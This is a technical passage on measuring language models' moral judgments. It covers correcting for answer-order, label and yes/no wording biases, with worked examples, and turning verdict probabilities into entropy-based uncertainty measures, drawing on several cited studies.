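On the 120 pairs kept for the final test, replacing a bad history with a good one raised the probability of the most moral action by 15.4 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B, but by only 0.1 points in OLMo 2 1B. Five of the eight models showed a statistically clear effect in both probability and log-odds. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the effect was clear only in log-odds, which rose by 1.10. Its probability rose by 4.3 points, but that estimate was uncertain. Log-odds give more weight to changes in probability near 0 and 1, so the two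 scales can give different results.

Rotation balances label and position bias together but does not separate them, because the labels appear to stay in the same printed order. It also uses only three of the six possible orders. If the original options are to return "all", "half" or "none", in that order, "half" comes directly after "all" in two of the three rotations and never directly before it. If a model's answers depend on which option follows which, correcting for that would require all six orders.

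The averaging step leaves a small error as well. Suppose a model has no preference among the three actions, but its label biases are +1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The labels then get probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The log-odds of any one action against the other two are 0.69, −1.13 and −2.31 in the three rotations, and their average corresponds to a probability of 0.285 instead of the correct 0.333. The error arises because the log-odds calculation adds the probabilities of the other two actions before taking the logarithm. Averaging each action's logprob over the rotations and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes the label biases exactly. La Cava and Tagarelli compare histories under the same labels, so much of this error should cancel in their results, but it would remain in a verdict on a single dilemma.

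### Estimating the bias once and dividing it out

Rotating every question multiplies the number of prompts by the number of options. Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, PriDe, which estimates the bias on a few questions and reuses it on the rest. They assume that the probability of a label is proportional to the product of two factors. One is the model's prior for the label, meaning its preference for that label whatever the label stands for, and the other is its belief in the option. In logarithms, for label d and option o,

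$$\log P_{\text{observed}}(d) = \log P_{\text{prior}}(d) + \log P_{\text{belief}}(o) + \text{constant}$$

The method has four steps:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5 percent, and ask each one in every rotation.
2. For each question, average the logprob of each label over the rotations. Every option has carried every label once, so the beliefs add the same amount to each label. Rescaling then gives the prior for that question.
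3. Average these priors over the sample.
4. Ask every remaining question once, divide each label's probability by its prior, and rescale.

In the doctor's case, A has verdict probabilities of 0.80 and 0.50 in the two orders, and B has 0.20 and 0.50. Averaging the logarithms and rescaling gives a prior of 0.667 for A and 0.333 for B. Dividing the original readings of 0.80 and 0.20 by this prior gives 1.2 and 0.6, which rescale to 0.667 and 0.333, the same result as from the two equations. Suppose another dilemma, asked only once, gives A 0.70 and B 0.30. Dividing by the same prior and rescaling gives 0.54 and 0.46, so an apparently clear verdict becomes almost an even split.

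With four options and a 5 percent sample, PriDe needs 1.15 times as many prompts as asking each question once. On a set of science questions, it lowered the standard deviation of recall by 5.6 points on average. Rotating the options in every question lowered it by 8.6 points but took four times as many prompts as asking once. PriDe's prior includes position bias as well as label bias, because the prompts never separate a letter from its position. PriDe also can't correct a mismatch between the first-token answer and the model's written reply. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports two older chat models whose first token and written answer disagreed on more than half of the questions. In both models, the written answers had less selection bias than the first-token answers corrected with PriDe.

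In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed an older method that estimates the bias without real questions. The researcher replaces the question with something meaningless, such as "N/A", reads the answer probabilities, and divides the real question's probabilities by them. If an empty version of the doctor's prompt gave A 0.60 and B 0.40, the corrected verdict probability would be 0.73, compared with 0.667 from the swap. The two methods agree only if the model's bias on an empty question is the same as its bias on the dilemma.

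In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested this calibration on Llama 3.1 8B. The calibration raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points on questions with two or three answers, but on four-option MMLU questions it lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points and made the model's letter choices more uneven. The instruction-tuned version lost less than 2 points on MMLU.

Bhatt and Ivanova's correction subtracts each label's average logprob over about 100 calibration questions. The right answers to these questions must be spread evenly over the labels, but moral dilemmas have no right answers. If the calibration set always listed the rule-following action as A, the correction would remove a real preference for following rules along with the label bias. Including every calibration dilemma in both orders avoids this, because each action then appears equally often under each label.

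### Whether the bias is the same for every dilemma

Both PriDe and the correction by Bhatt and Ivanova assume that a label adds the same amount to the log-odds on every question. That addition changes a probability near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1. For example, a bias of 0.693 doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.667 but one of 0.98 only to 0.99. Reordering the options should therefore change close verdicts most often, even if the bias is constant.

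Ok and colleagues found this pattern in 41 open-weight models and 12 question sets. They called a question flipped if the model's chosen option changed across the rotations. For a typical model and question set, a flipped question had a smaller gap between its two leading options than an unflipped one 85 percent of the time.

Ok and colleagues' test of PriDe is evidence against a constant bias. If each letter had one fixed bias, dividing it out would make a model choose the same option in every order, apart from ties. PriDe spread the choices more evenly across the letters but hardly reduced the number of flipped questions, so many answers still depended on the order. On sets with at least three options, 3.5 percent of the questions stopped flipping and 2.7 percent started. The remaining flips could come from errors in the estimated prior or from biases that differ between questions. The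 test did not separate these causes.

Combining two orders of the same question worked better. Ok and colleagues multiplied each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reversed order. This stopped the answer from flipping on 15.9 percent of the questions and made it start flipping on 0.9 percent. In about two in five of the cases where the flipping stopped, the stable answer was wrong, so a verdict that no longer depends on order isn't necessarily better. With two options, multiplying the probabilities is equivalent to averaging the log-odds, as in the doctor's case. With four, combining the two orders cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones.

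Evidence is mixed on whether a bias estimate carries over to other material. Zheng and colleagues found that priors estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 percent of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. By this strict standard, 22 percent of transfers between question sets succeeded, as did 10 percent of those between models or between prompt formats. A bias measured on exam questions is therefore a poor basis for correcting moral verdicts, especially if the prompt also differs.

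A researcher can test the assumption on a pilot set of dilemmas. If x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are the log-odds of the same verdict in the two orders, the bias on that dilemma is (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)/2. If the assumption holds, the bias should be nearly the same for every dilemma. Suppose instead that it averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.60. For a new dilemma with log-odds of 1.39 in a single order, subtracting the average bias gives 0.69, or a verdict probability of 0.67. If the dilemma's own bias were one standard deviation above or below the average, the correct probability would be 0.52 or 0.78. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the range would be only 0.65 to 0.68, and using the average would introduce little error.

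For dilemmas with two options, reusing the estimate saves at most one prompt per dilemma. Each prompt needs only one forward pass, so with an open-weight model it is usually better to present every dilemma in both orders and publish both readings.

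## Correcting yes/no questions

A researcher can also pose the doctor's dilemma as a yes/no question: "Do you approve of the doctor warning the partner? Answer yes or no." If the model answers "no", it may disapprove of the warning, but it may also favour the word "no" or whichever answer the prompt prints last. Printing "no or yes" instead changes the word's position, but "no" still means disapproval. To separate a preference for the word from the verdict, the researcher needs a polarity flip, which reverses the question: "Do you oppose the doctor warning the partner?" A model that approves of the warning now has to answer "no".

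### Models that answer "no" both ways

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that most of the models tested leaned toward "no" in moral dilemmas, while people did not. The first study gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 13 of these were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, and the other nine were choices between self-interest and the good of a group.

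In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did. Psychologists call this omission bias, and it is easy to mistake for a bias toward answering "no" when each dilemma has only one yes/no question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate needs help. Answering "no" to "Do you leave the meeting?" means doing nothing, but answering "no" to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" means leaving. A model with only an omission bias would answer "no" and then "yes", while a model biased toward the word "no" would give that answer both times and contradict itself.

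Cheung and colleagues reworded their dilemmas in this way for a second study, with 474 people, and found that the wording could reverse a model's advice. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. According to 404 Media, the yes-no bias in the third study averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

The fourth study looked for the source of the bias by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the version tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases, but that the base model and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Chatbot training is therefore a likely cause, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

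### The flip pair

Huang (2026) accepted these findings and asked what the bias consists of. In July the paper was titled *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*. By November he had tested more models, changed his conclusion and renamed the paper *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The figures here come from the November version, which is the one to cite.

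He used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them copied word for word from Cheung and colleagues. In each, the action with better overall consequences conflicts with a moral rule. He tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, most of which differ only in how much reasoning he requested. He sampled 1,353,104 replies, about 1.22 million of them to questions with two permitted answers. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because several models refused to answer the two about veterinary care.

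The basic unit is a flip pair, two prompts that differ in one word: "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE". Let p<sub>+</sub> be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it, and p<sub>−</sub> the same probability when "no" endorses it. The half-sum estimates the model's stance on the action, and the difference measures the bias:

$$\text{stance} = \frac{p_+ + p_-}{2}, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

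In an invented example, a model gives "yes" a verdict probability of 0.50 when asked whether it approves of the doctor warning the partner, and 0.20 when asked whether it opposes the warning. Then p<sub>+</sub> is 0.50 and p<sub>−</sub> is 0.80, so the stance is 0.65 in favour of warning and the bias is −0.30, toward "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would report an even split.

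A bias of −1 means the model always answers "no", and +1 means it always answers "yes". The average share of "yes" over the two questions is (1 + b)/2, or 0.35 in this example.

Drawing more replies to the same prompt doesn't reveal this bias. Huang also asked for ratings of each action on several logically equivalent scales. In the median configuration, only about 10 percent of the variation across those scales came from chance differences between repeated replies, and the rest came from the form of the question.

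### Crossing the question with the printed order

In both prompts of the flip pair, "no" comes last. Huang therefore asked each pair again with "no" printed before "yes". If b<sub>1</sub> is the bias with "yes" first and b<sub>2</sub> the bias with "no" first, then

$$\text{word} = \frac{b_1 + b_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{b_1 - b_2}{2}$$

The two parts add up to b<sub>1</sub>, the total bias in the usual order. A negative word part means a bias toward "no", and a negative position part means a bias toward the answer printed last.

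Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a total bias of −0.91, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the position, so it answered "no" about 95 percent of the time, averaged over "approve" and "oppose". The same figures imply a bias of −0.49 when "no" comes first, so the model would still answer "no" about three-quarters of the time. Balancing the printed order would therefore leave most of the bias in place.

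For these estimates, Huang used only sets in which all four prompts got readable answers. For Sonnet 4.5, that was only 43 percent of the planned sets. The bias is large enough that its direction is hardly in doubt, but its exact size is less certain.

### Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels

The word part still has two possible causes, because "no" is both a word and a negative verdict. To separate them, Huang told the models to answer with a letter, for example "A" for yes or "B" for no. He asked both questions with each combination of letter assignment and printed order, which makes eight prompts per dilemma.

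Each reply counts as +1 if it affirms and −1 if it denies, whatever letter it uses. A preference for a letter or a position favours the affirmative verdict in four of the prompts and the negative one in the other four, so it cancels in the average. The model's stance cancels too, because approving of an action means affirming one question and denying the other. The average therefore measures the verdict attachment, which is the model's tendency to affirm or deny regardless of its stance.

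Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was only +0.04, though this covers just 11 dilemmas. The model's pull toward "no" therefore seems to come mostly from the word itself. Huang's tests of 13 label pairs, including symbols, numerals and yes/no words in several languages, support this. Preferences for a label generally grew stronger as the labels came closer to real words for yes and no.

GPT-5.6 Luna gave the opposite result. With "yes" and "no" and reasoning off, its total bias was −0.08 and the word part was −0.03, so an audit that balanced polarity and order would have found almost no bias. With letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42. We can calculate from Huang's averages that Luna affirmed approving of the action in 57 percent of replies and opposing it in 85 percent.

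It is unclear why the attachment does not appear when the answers are words. If the pulls add up, Luna must also have a pull of about −0.45 toward the word "no" that hides the attachment. The yes/no prompts can't test this, because telling a model to write "yes" for no wouldn't make sense. Alternatively, the letter format may create the attachment. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments can change when "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)", so labels that look neutral may still affect the answer. Huang repeated the crossing with other labels, and Luna's attachment was positive in all 15 combinations of label pair and reasoning setting, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42.

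Averaging over both polarities removes verdict attachment from the estimated stance. A study that uses only "Do you approve?" does not remove it, even if it balances the letters and their order. For Luna, such a study would find mild approval of actions that the model opposes on balance.

The Luna result is also why the paper has a new title. In July, Huang had tested fewer models and reported a verdict attachment of about zero in every frontier model. He concluded that the bias came from answer order and wording, "not shifts in moral judgment". In the November tests, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini also had attachments above +0.2 with reasoning off. The paper now describes the yes-no bias as a sum of separate effects that differ from model to model, so no single adjustment can correct a score from one wording.

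### What requested reasoning changed

Reasoning reduced the largest biases. In replies to matching prompts, it moved the total bias toward zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5.

But models often did not reason when asked to. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5 percent of calls, and with a budget of 8,000 tokens it used a median of seven. It used substantially more only at maximum effort, where the median was 656. The position part of its bias then shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but the word part did not clearly change. Huang collected the maximum-effort replies about two weeks after the others, so a change in the hosted model could explain some of the difference.

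More reasoning did not always reduce bias. In GPT-5.4 mini, the total bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort. In Luna, the total hardly changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but the verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, an improvement that the total alone does not show. A study that turns reasoning on should therefore report how many reasoning tokens the model used and measure each part of the bias again.

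### When "approve" and "oppose" are not opposites

The flip pair works only if "approve" and "oppose" are opposites. A person who is neutral about the doctor warning the partner could honestly answer "no" to both questions, and the flip pair would record a strong pull toward "no". Huang says the two words are meant to be complements and concedes that data with only two possible answers can't fully separate neutrality from bias. He also gives evidence that neutrality isn't the main explanation. Both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, but only Sonnet had a strong pull toward "no". When the models could answer in their own words, nearly all their replies committed to one course of action.

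Neutrality can't explain Luna's attachment either, since a neutral respondent would deny both statements and Luna tended to affirm both. Mixed feelings might explain it, because people sometimes say they approve of a decision in one respect and oppose it in another, and a model trained on their writing could do the same.

A supplement to the November paper tests the assumption by rewriting the whole question. In the doctor's case, the pair might become "Do you warn the partner?" and "Do you keep the patient's confidence?" Huang ran this version on three models with reasoning off.

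| Model and measure | One word changed | Whole question rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, total bias | −0.91 | −0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, word part | −0.70 | −0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, total bias | −0.74 | −0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, word part | −0.40 | −0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, word part | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, verdict attachment (A and B) | +0.42 | +0.13 |

With two other label pairs, Luna's attachment fell from +0.39 to +0.13 and from +0.38 to +0.07. The 95 percent intervals for all three new values include zero, but the intervals for the three differences exclude it, so the drop is clear. Luna gave the same answer to an identical prompt only 86 percent of the time across the two rounds of collection, but its average stance on those prompts hardly changed. The headline figure of +0.42 therefore describes how Luna responds to "approve" and "oppose" with letter answers,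 and is weak evidence of a general tendency to affirm.

The Claude results hold up better. A respondent who is neutral between approving and opposing must still either warn the partner or keep quiet, so neutrality is a poor explanation for answering "no" to both rewritten questions. Some of the stronger bias may come from a tendency to decline any proposed action. Both Claude models leaned toward the negative verdict in the rewritten version when the labels were plus and minus signs.

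All these estimates come from at most 18 dilemmas. Huang's intervals show how much the averages vary when he resamples the dilemmas. In his simulation, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 90 percent of the time, so small biases with intervals that barely exclude zero deserve little weight.

### The same crossing from logits

Huang sampled written answers at a temperature of 1, usually four to eight per prompt, and estimated each answer's probability from how often it appeared. A researcher with access to the logits can apply the same crossing without sampling.

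Let y be the log-odds of "yes" over "no" in one prompt, v the log-odds of approving of the doctor's warning, w the pull toward the answer "yes", and f the pull toward the answer printed first. The first two rows of the table are the flip pair from the earlier example.

| Question | Printed order | Log-odds of "yes" | Value | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? | yes, no | v + w + f | 0.00 | 0.50 |
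| Oppose? | yes, no | −v + w + f | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| Approve? | no, yes | v + w − f | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Oppose? | no, yes | −v + w − f | −1.00 | 0.27 |

If y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>4</sub> are the four values, then

$$v = \frac{y_1 - y_2 + y_3 - y_4}{4}, \qquad w = \frac{y_1 + y_2 + y_3 + y_4}{4}, \qquad f = \frac{y_1 + y_2 - y_3 - y_4}{4}$$

This gives v = 0.70, w = −0.50 and f = −0.20, so the corrected probability of approving is 0.67. The model leans toward "no" and toward the last answer, and together these pulls made a two-to-one verdict look like an even split. As with option labels, a fourth combination, (y<sub>1</sub> − y<sub>2</sub> − y<sub>3</sub> + y<sub>4</sub>)/4, should be zero if the pulls simply add up. It is zero here because the invented numbers follow the additive model exactly.

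The researcher finds the verdict attachment by running the eight prompts with letters and averaging the log-odds of the affirmative answer. Suppose the average is +0.30. If the attachment is the same with words as with letters, the pull toward the word itself is −0.50 − 0.30 = −0.80. The corrected verdict does not depend on this last step, since v already excludes both pulls.

Huang's figures are differences between probabilities, so they are not comparable with w and f, which are in log-odds. A pull of −0.50 in log-odds produces a bias of −0.24 on his scale when the model is undecided, but only −0.02 when v is 4. His totals therefore depend on how many dilemmas leave the model undecided, and he fits a separate decisiveness parameter to allow for this. The log-odds calculation avoids the problem only if the pull is the same size in close and clear cases.

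### A general pull toward "no"

Studies of other subjects don't show one consistent bias. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements whatever their content, which is called acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for this tendency on nine classification tasks that use legal documents in English, German and Polish. With one prompt, the model chose between two descriptions, such as "valid" and "void". With others, it had to say whether a clause was valid, whether it agreed that the clause was valid, or whether it disagreed.

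In English, changing the neutral choice to a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers for the second description by 31 to 203 percent. Braun concluded that the models are biased toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun's counts for "disagree" support a different conclusion. He compared the number of "no" answers with how often the model had chosen the second description in the neutral prompt, but "no, I don't disagree" means agreeing with the first description. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first description 2,915 times out of 3,394 in the neutral prompt. If it had been consistent, it would have answered "no" to the "disagree" question 2,915 times, but it did so only 1,390 times.

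Treating "agree" and "disagree" as a flip pair avoids the neutral prompt. The table is calculated from Braun's English counts. If a model's answers are consistent overall, the two shares of "yes" add up to 100 percent and the bias is zero.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
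| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

By this measure, four of the models were biased toward "yes" and GPT-4o had almost no bias. The prompts always listed "Yes" before "No", so the bias may be toward the first answer. Either way, a rise in "no" answers after a change of format does not by itself show a bias toward "no".

Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), found that the direction of the bias also depends on the type of question. They gave 16 open-weight models from four families factual questions with equally many correct "yes" and "no" answers, and measured how far each model's answers departed from an even split. On general knowledge questions, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, all four families leaned toward "yes". On questions about a short description of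 a situation, three of the four leaned toward "no". Instruction-tuned versions were less biased on average than base models, whereas in the Llama comparison by Cheung and colleagues, the chatbot version was the biased one. The two results may differ because training rewards accuracy on factual questions but may also reward caution on moral ones.

### Correcting the "yes" and "no" tokens

Bhatt and Ivanova tried two ways of removing the bias from the logprobs. The generic correction reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after nothing but the marker that starts a text, and subtracts those logprobs from the ones for each question. It assumes that the bias comes from how common the words are in general. The specific correction, the forerunner of their method for option labels, uses the average over n similar questions, Q<sub>1</sub> to Q<sub>n</sub>:

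$$c = \frac{1}{2n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(\text{yes} \mid Q_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(\text{no} \mid Q_i)\right)$$

The researcher subtracts c from the logprob of "yes" and adds it to the logprob of "no", which makes the average log-odds zero. The paper gives the opposite signs, which would double the bias. If the mean logprobs are −1.60 for "yes" and −0.60 for "no", c is −0.50, and the correction raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1.

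The generic correction was unreliable. In one test, it removed only 56 percent of the average bias, and in another it replaced the bias with one of about the same size in the opposite direction. The specific correction removed 91 to 106 percent of the average bias and slightly raised average accuracy in all four tests. With the later version, Bhatt and Ivanova raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension questions from 59 to 88 percent. The instruction-tuned Llama, which was less biased before correction, gained only 2 points.

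As with option labels, the researcher has to balance a calibration set of moral dilemmas by design, in this case by asking about each dilemma in both polarities. If the model's stance adds v to the log-odds of "yes" in one question, it subtracts v in the other, so the stance cancels in the average and only the pulls remain. In the doctor's case, the average over the two prompts in the usual order is (0.00 − 1.40)/2 = −0.70. Subtracting this from the first reading of 0.00 gives the corrected log-odds of 0.70.

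The calibration questions also have to be worded like the later ones. Huang's rewritten questions increased the word part of the bias in all three models, so an estimate made with "approve" and "oppose" would undercorrect answers to "Do you warn the partner?"

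## From a verdict probability to a measure of uncertainty

Correcting for order and labels lowered the verdict probability in the doctor case from 0.80 to 0.667. Warning the partner is still the more probable verdict, but by a smaller margin. Researchers often convert a verdict probability into a measure of how close the two verdicts are, regardless of which one leads, and call the result the model's moral uncertainty.

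### Margin and entropy

The margin is the difference between the two verdict probabilities. If one of them is q, the other is 1 − q and the margin is |2q − 1|. It is 0 for an even split and 1 when one verdict has all the probability. Binary entropy runs the other way, from 1 bit for an even split to 0:

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

For a verdict probability of 0.80, this gives 0.80 × 0.322 + 0.20 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits.

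| Verdict probability | Log-odds | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.667 | 0.69 | 0.333 | 0.918 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.722 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 0.469 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 0.081 |

Entropy changes slowly near an even split. At odds of two to one it is still 0.918 bits, so a reader could mistake a moderate lean for near-total indecision. Neither entropy nor the margin shows which verdict is more probable, since both are the same at 0.20 as at 0.80.

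The entropy also depends on which outcomes the researcher counts. The rescaled probabilities of the four answer tokens in the doctor's A/B table have an entropy of 1.27 bits, but more than half a bit of that is uncertainty about whether a space precedes the letter. Scherrer and colleagues avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all replies that express the same choice and defining entropy over the resulting actions. Counting replies without a letter as a third outcome, alongside A and B, gives 1.30 bits because it adds the uncertainty about whether the model will give a letter. Researchers also have to state the units, since 0.722 bits becomes 0.500 nats when the entropy is computed with natural logarithms.

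### When averaging creates uncertainty

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.90 whichever action A stands for. The verdict probability of warning the partner is then 0.90 in the original order and 0.10 after the swap. The average is 0.50, which has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, although the model answers each prompt firmly, with an entropy of only 0.469 bits. A model that gave 0.50 in both orders would have the same average and the same total entropy.

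Averaging the log-odds doesn't remove the problem, because the corrected log-odds are also zero. Zero is a fair estimate of the model's lean between the two actions, but it describes the model's answers badly, because the model doesn't split its probability evenly on either prompt.

The two models differ in where their entropy comes from. Let q<sub>z</sub> be the verdict probability in prompt form z, k the number of forms, and q̄ the average over forms. The total entropy is the average entropy within the forms plus a remainder, D, that comes from differences between them:

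$$H(\bar q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z} H(q_z) + D$$

| Case | Two orders | Total | Within prompts | From prompt form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the letter A | 0.90, 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Evenly split in both orders | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| The doctor's example | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.934 | 0.861 | 0.073 |

Scherrer and colleagues report both parts. They average the entropy within question forms, and their measure of consistency across forms equals 1 − D when the logarithms have base 2. Their survey has 687 scenarios where one action is clearly preferable, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, and most models chose that action. Some of the exceptions were uncertain because their answers changed with the wording, while others were uncertain whatever the wording. In 680 ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, but a few had clear preferences. The researchers warn that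 a model is hard to interpret if it answers firmly in each form but inconsistently across forms.

The split also depends on the weight given to each form, which Scherrer and colleagues leave to the analyst. If nine in ten users listed warning the partner first, the letter-following model would recommend warning the partner 82 percent of the time, and its total entropy would be 0.68 bits instead of 1.

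For a model that reasons before answering, the same formula applies with passages of reasoning in place of question forms. In the earlier example, the probability of A was 0.99 after seven of ten passages and 0.02 after the other three. The total entropy is 0.88 bits, but the entropy after each passage averages only 0.10 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty is therefore about which passage the model will write.

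### Confidence in 32 models

Kwon and colleagues measured uncertainty from the tokens "1" and "2" in their dilemmas about a self-driving car. They generated 1,000 scenarios for each of nine moral dimensions, such as young against old or more lives against fewer, and gave all 9,000 to 32 open models. They define confidence as the squared margin, which is 0.36 for a verdict probability of 0.80.

Confidence varied more between models than between dimensions. Most Gemma models were confident regardless of the scenario, while the Llama models tended to be less confident. In the Moral Machine experiment, a survey of human choices in such dilemmas, people strongly preferred to save the larger group but were divided over whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both questions.

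Kwon and colleagues conclude that a model's architecture and training shape its moral uncertainty more than the subject does. But a bias toward one case number could produce the same pattern. Although the car swerves in Case 1 of some sample prompts and in Case 2 of others, they report no test that gives a model the same scenario in both orders. Varying the order between scenarios can cancel the bias in a model's average preferences, but not in the squared margin, which is positive whichever case the model favors. A model that always gave "1" a probability of 0.95 would score 0.81 out of 1 for confidence in all nine dimensions.

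The researchers also split the entropy, but by scenario, whereas Scherrer and colleagues split it by question form. They call the average entropy within scenarios conditional entropy, and the remainder mutual information. The arithmetic is the same, but the remainder means something different, because a model should give the same verdict on two forms of one question, while two scenarios may call for different verdicts. Suppose a model always saves the larger group, and so gives Case 1 a probability of 0.99 in half the scenarios and 0.01 in the other half. Its total entropy is 1 bit, its conditional entropy is 0.08 and its mutual information is 0.92, yet it is hardly uncertain about any scenario. Mutual information over scenarios measures how much the answer depends on the scenario, and only conditional entropy measures the uncertainty within each one.

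This distinction affects how to interpret the paper's main experiment, which used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Developers normally use dropout only in training, but Kwon and colleagues used it while the models were answering. They applied it to the attention layers, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They then compared the models' preferences with human ones, using written answers to 10,000 further scenarios. For each of nine dimensions, they estimated how much an attribute, such as being young, changes the chance of being spared. They measured alignment by the distance between a model's nine estimates and the human ones.

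With a dropout rate of 10 percent, the distance fell in 24 of the 32 models, rose in seven and stayed the same in one. It fell from 0.703 to 0.550 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 1.808 to 1.300 in Qwen3-1.7B, but rose from 0.958 to 1.066 in Qwen2.5-14B. The improvements mostly remained when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "Option A" and "Option B", though the one in Llama-3.2-3B shrank from 0.28 to 0.11.

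Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to human judgments, but their entropy figures don't fit this explanation well. Dropout raised total entropy and mutual information but left conditional entropy almost unchanged, so the models were about as uncertain within a scenario, on average, as before. Only the change in mutual information was associated with the change in distance from human judgments. It would be more accurate to say that the models' answers varied more from one scenario to the next.

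Some of that extra variation may be noise. Dropout disturbs the network differently on each run, so with only one run per scenario, the random scatter counts as mutual information. If dropout randomly moved a model's probability from 0.50 to either 0.30 or 0.70, its mutual information would rise from 0 to 0.12 bits even though the model was no more sensitive to content. Noise can also shorten the distance to human preferences by weakening preferences that were too strong. That is less likely to explain the change in Qwen3-8B, which tended to save the smaller group without dropout and preferred the larger group with it.

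### A near tie or a soft mapping

An entropy of 0.918 bits can come from a model with almost no preference between two actions, or from one with a clear preference that has little effect on its answers. Separating these cases requires a measure of the preference that does not come from the binary answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang obtains one from ratings. He had each model rate the acceptability of an action and its alternative under 24 conditions, which varied the scale, its direction and the wording. The stance θ is the average rating of the action minus that of the alternative, and runs from −1 to 1. For the two halves of a flip pair, he then fits the probability of endorsing the action as

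$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

The framing offset, m, is how much the form of the question shifts the stance. The decisiveness scale, s, sets how gradually the probability rises from near 0 to near 1 as the stance passes the tie, so a small s gives an abrupt jump. In log-odds, the formula is (θ ± m)/s.

Huang's estimates of s range from 0.03 to 0.95. Without an offset, a verdict probability of 0.667 means θ/s is 0.69. For a model with an s of 0.03, the stance θ would be 0.02, almost an exact tie. With an s of 0.95, it would be 0.66, a strong preference for warning the partner. The entropy is 0.918 bits in both cases.

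A high scale s reflects how weakly the logits respond to the stance, before any sampling. It is distinct from the sampling temperature, which was 1 for every reply. Huang checked this in two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, by comparing how often each answer appeared with its probability according to the logits. The frequencies and probabilities agreed closely, with fitted temperatures of 0.90 and 1.00, while s was 0.27 and 0.30. Turning on reasoning roughly halved s in both models.

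The fit also helps explain why some models have small average biases. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas. An offset would easily show on such dilemmas, but its estimated offset from the answer word was only −0.03 (95 percent interval −0.12 to 0.09). Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and according to the fit, its small average bias comes from two large offsets in opposite directions, one toward "no" and one toward the answer printed first. For Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, s was so small that the answers barely constrain m.

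Comparing s between models is risky because each model's stance is measured on its own scale. If a model used only the middle half of the rating scale, its θ values would be halved, and so would the fitted m and s, even though its binary answers had not changed. Huang notes that coherent ratings do not establish a common unit across models.

### Token probabilities and stated chances

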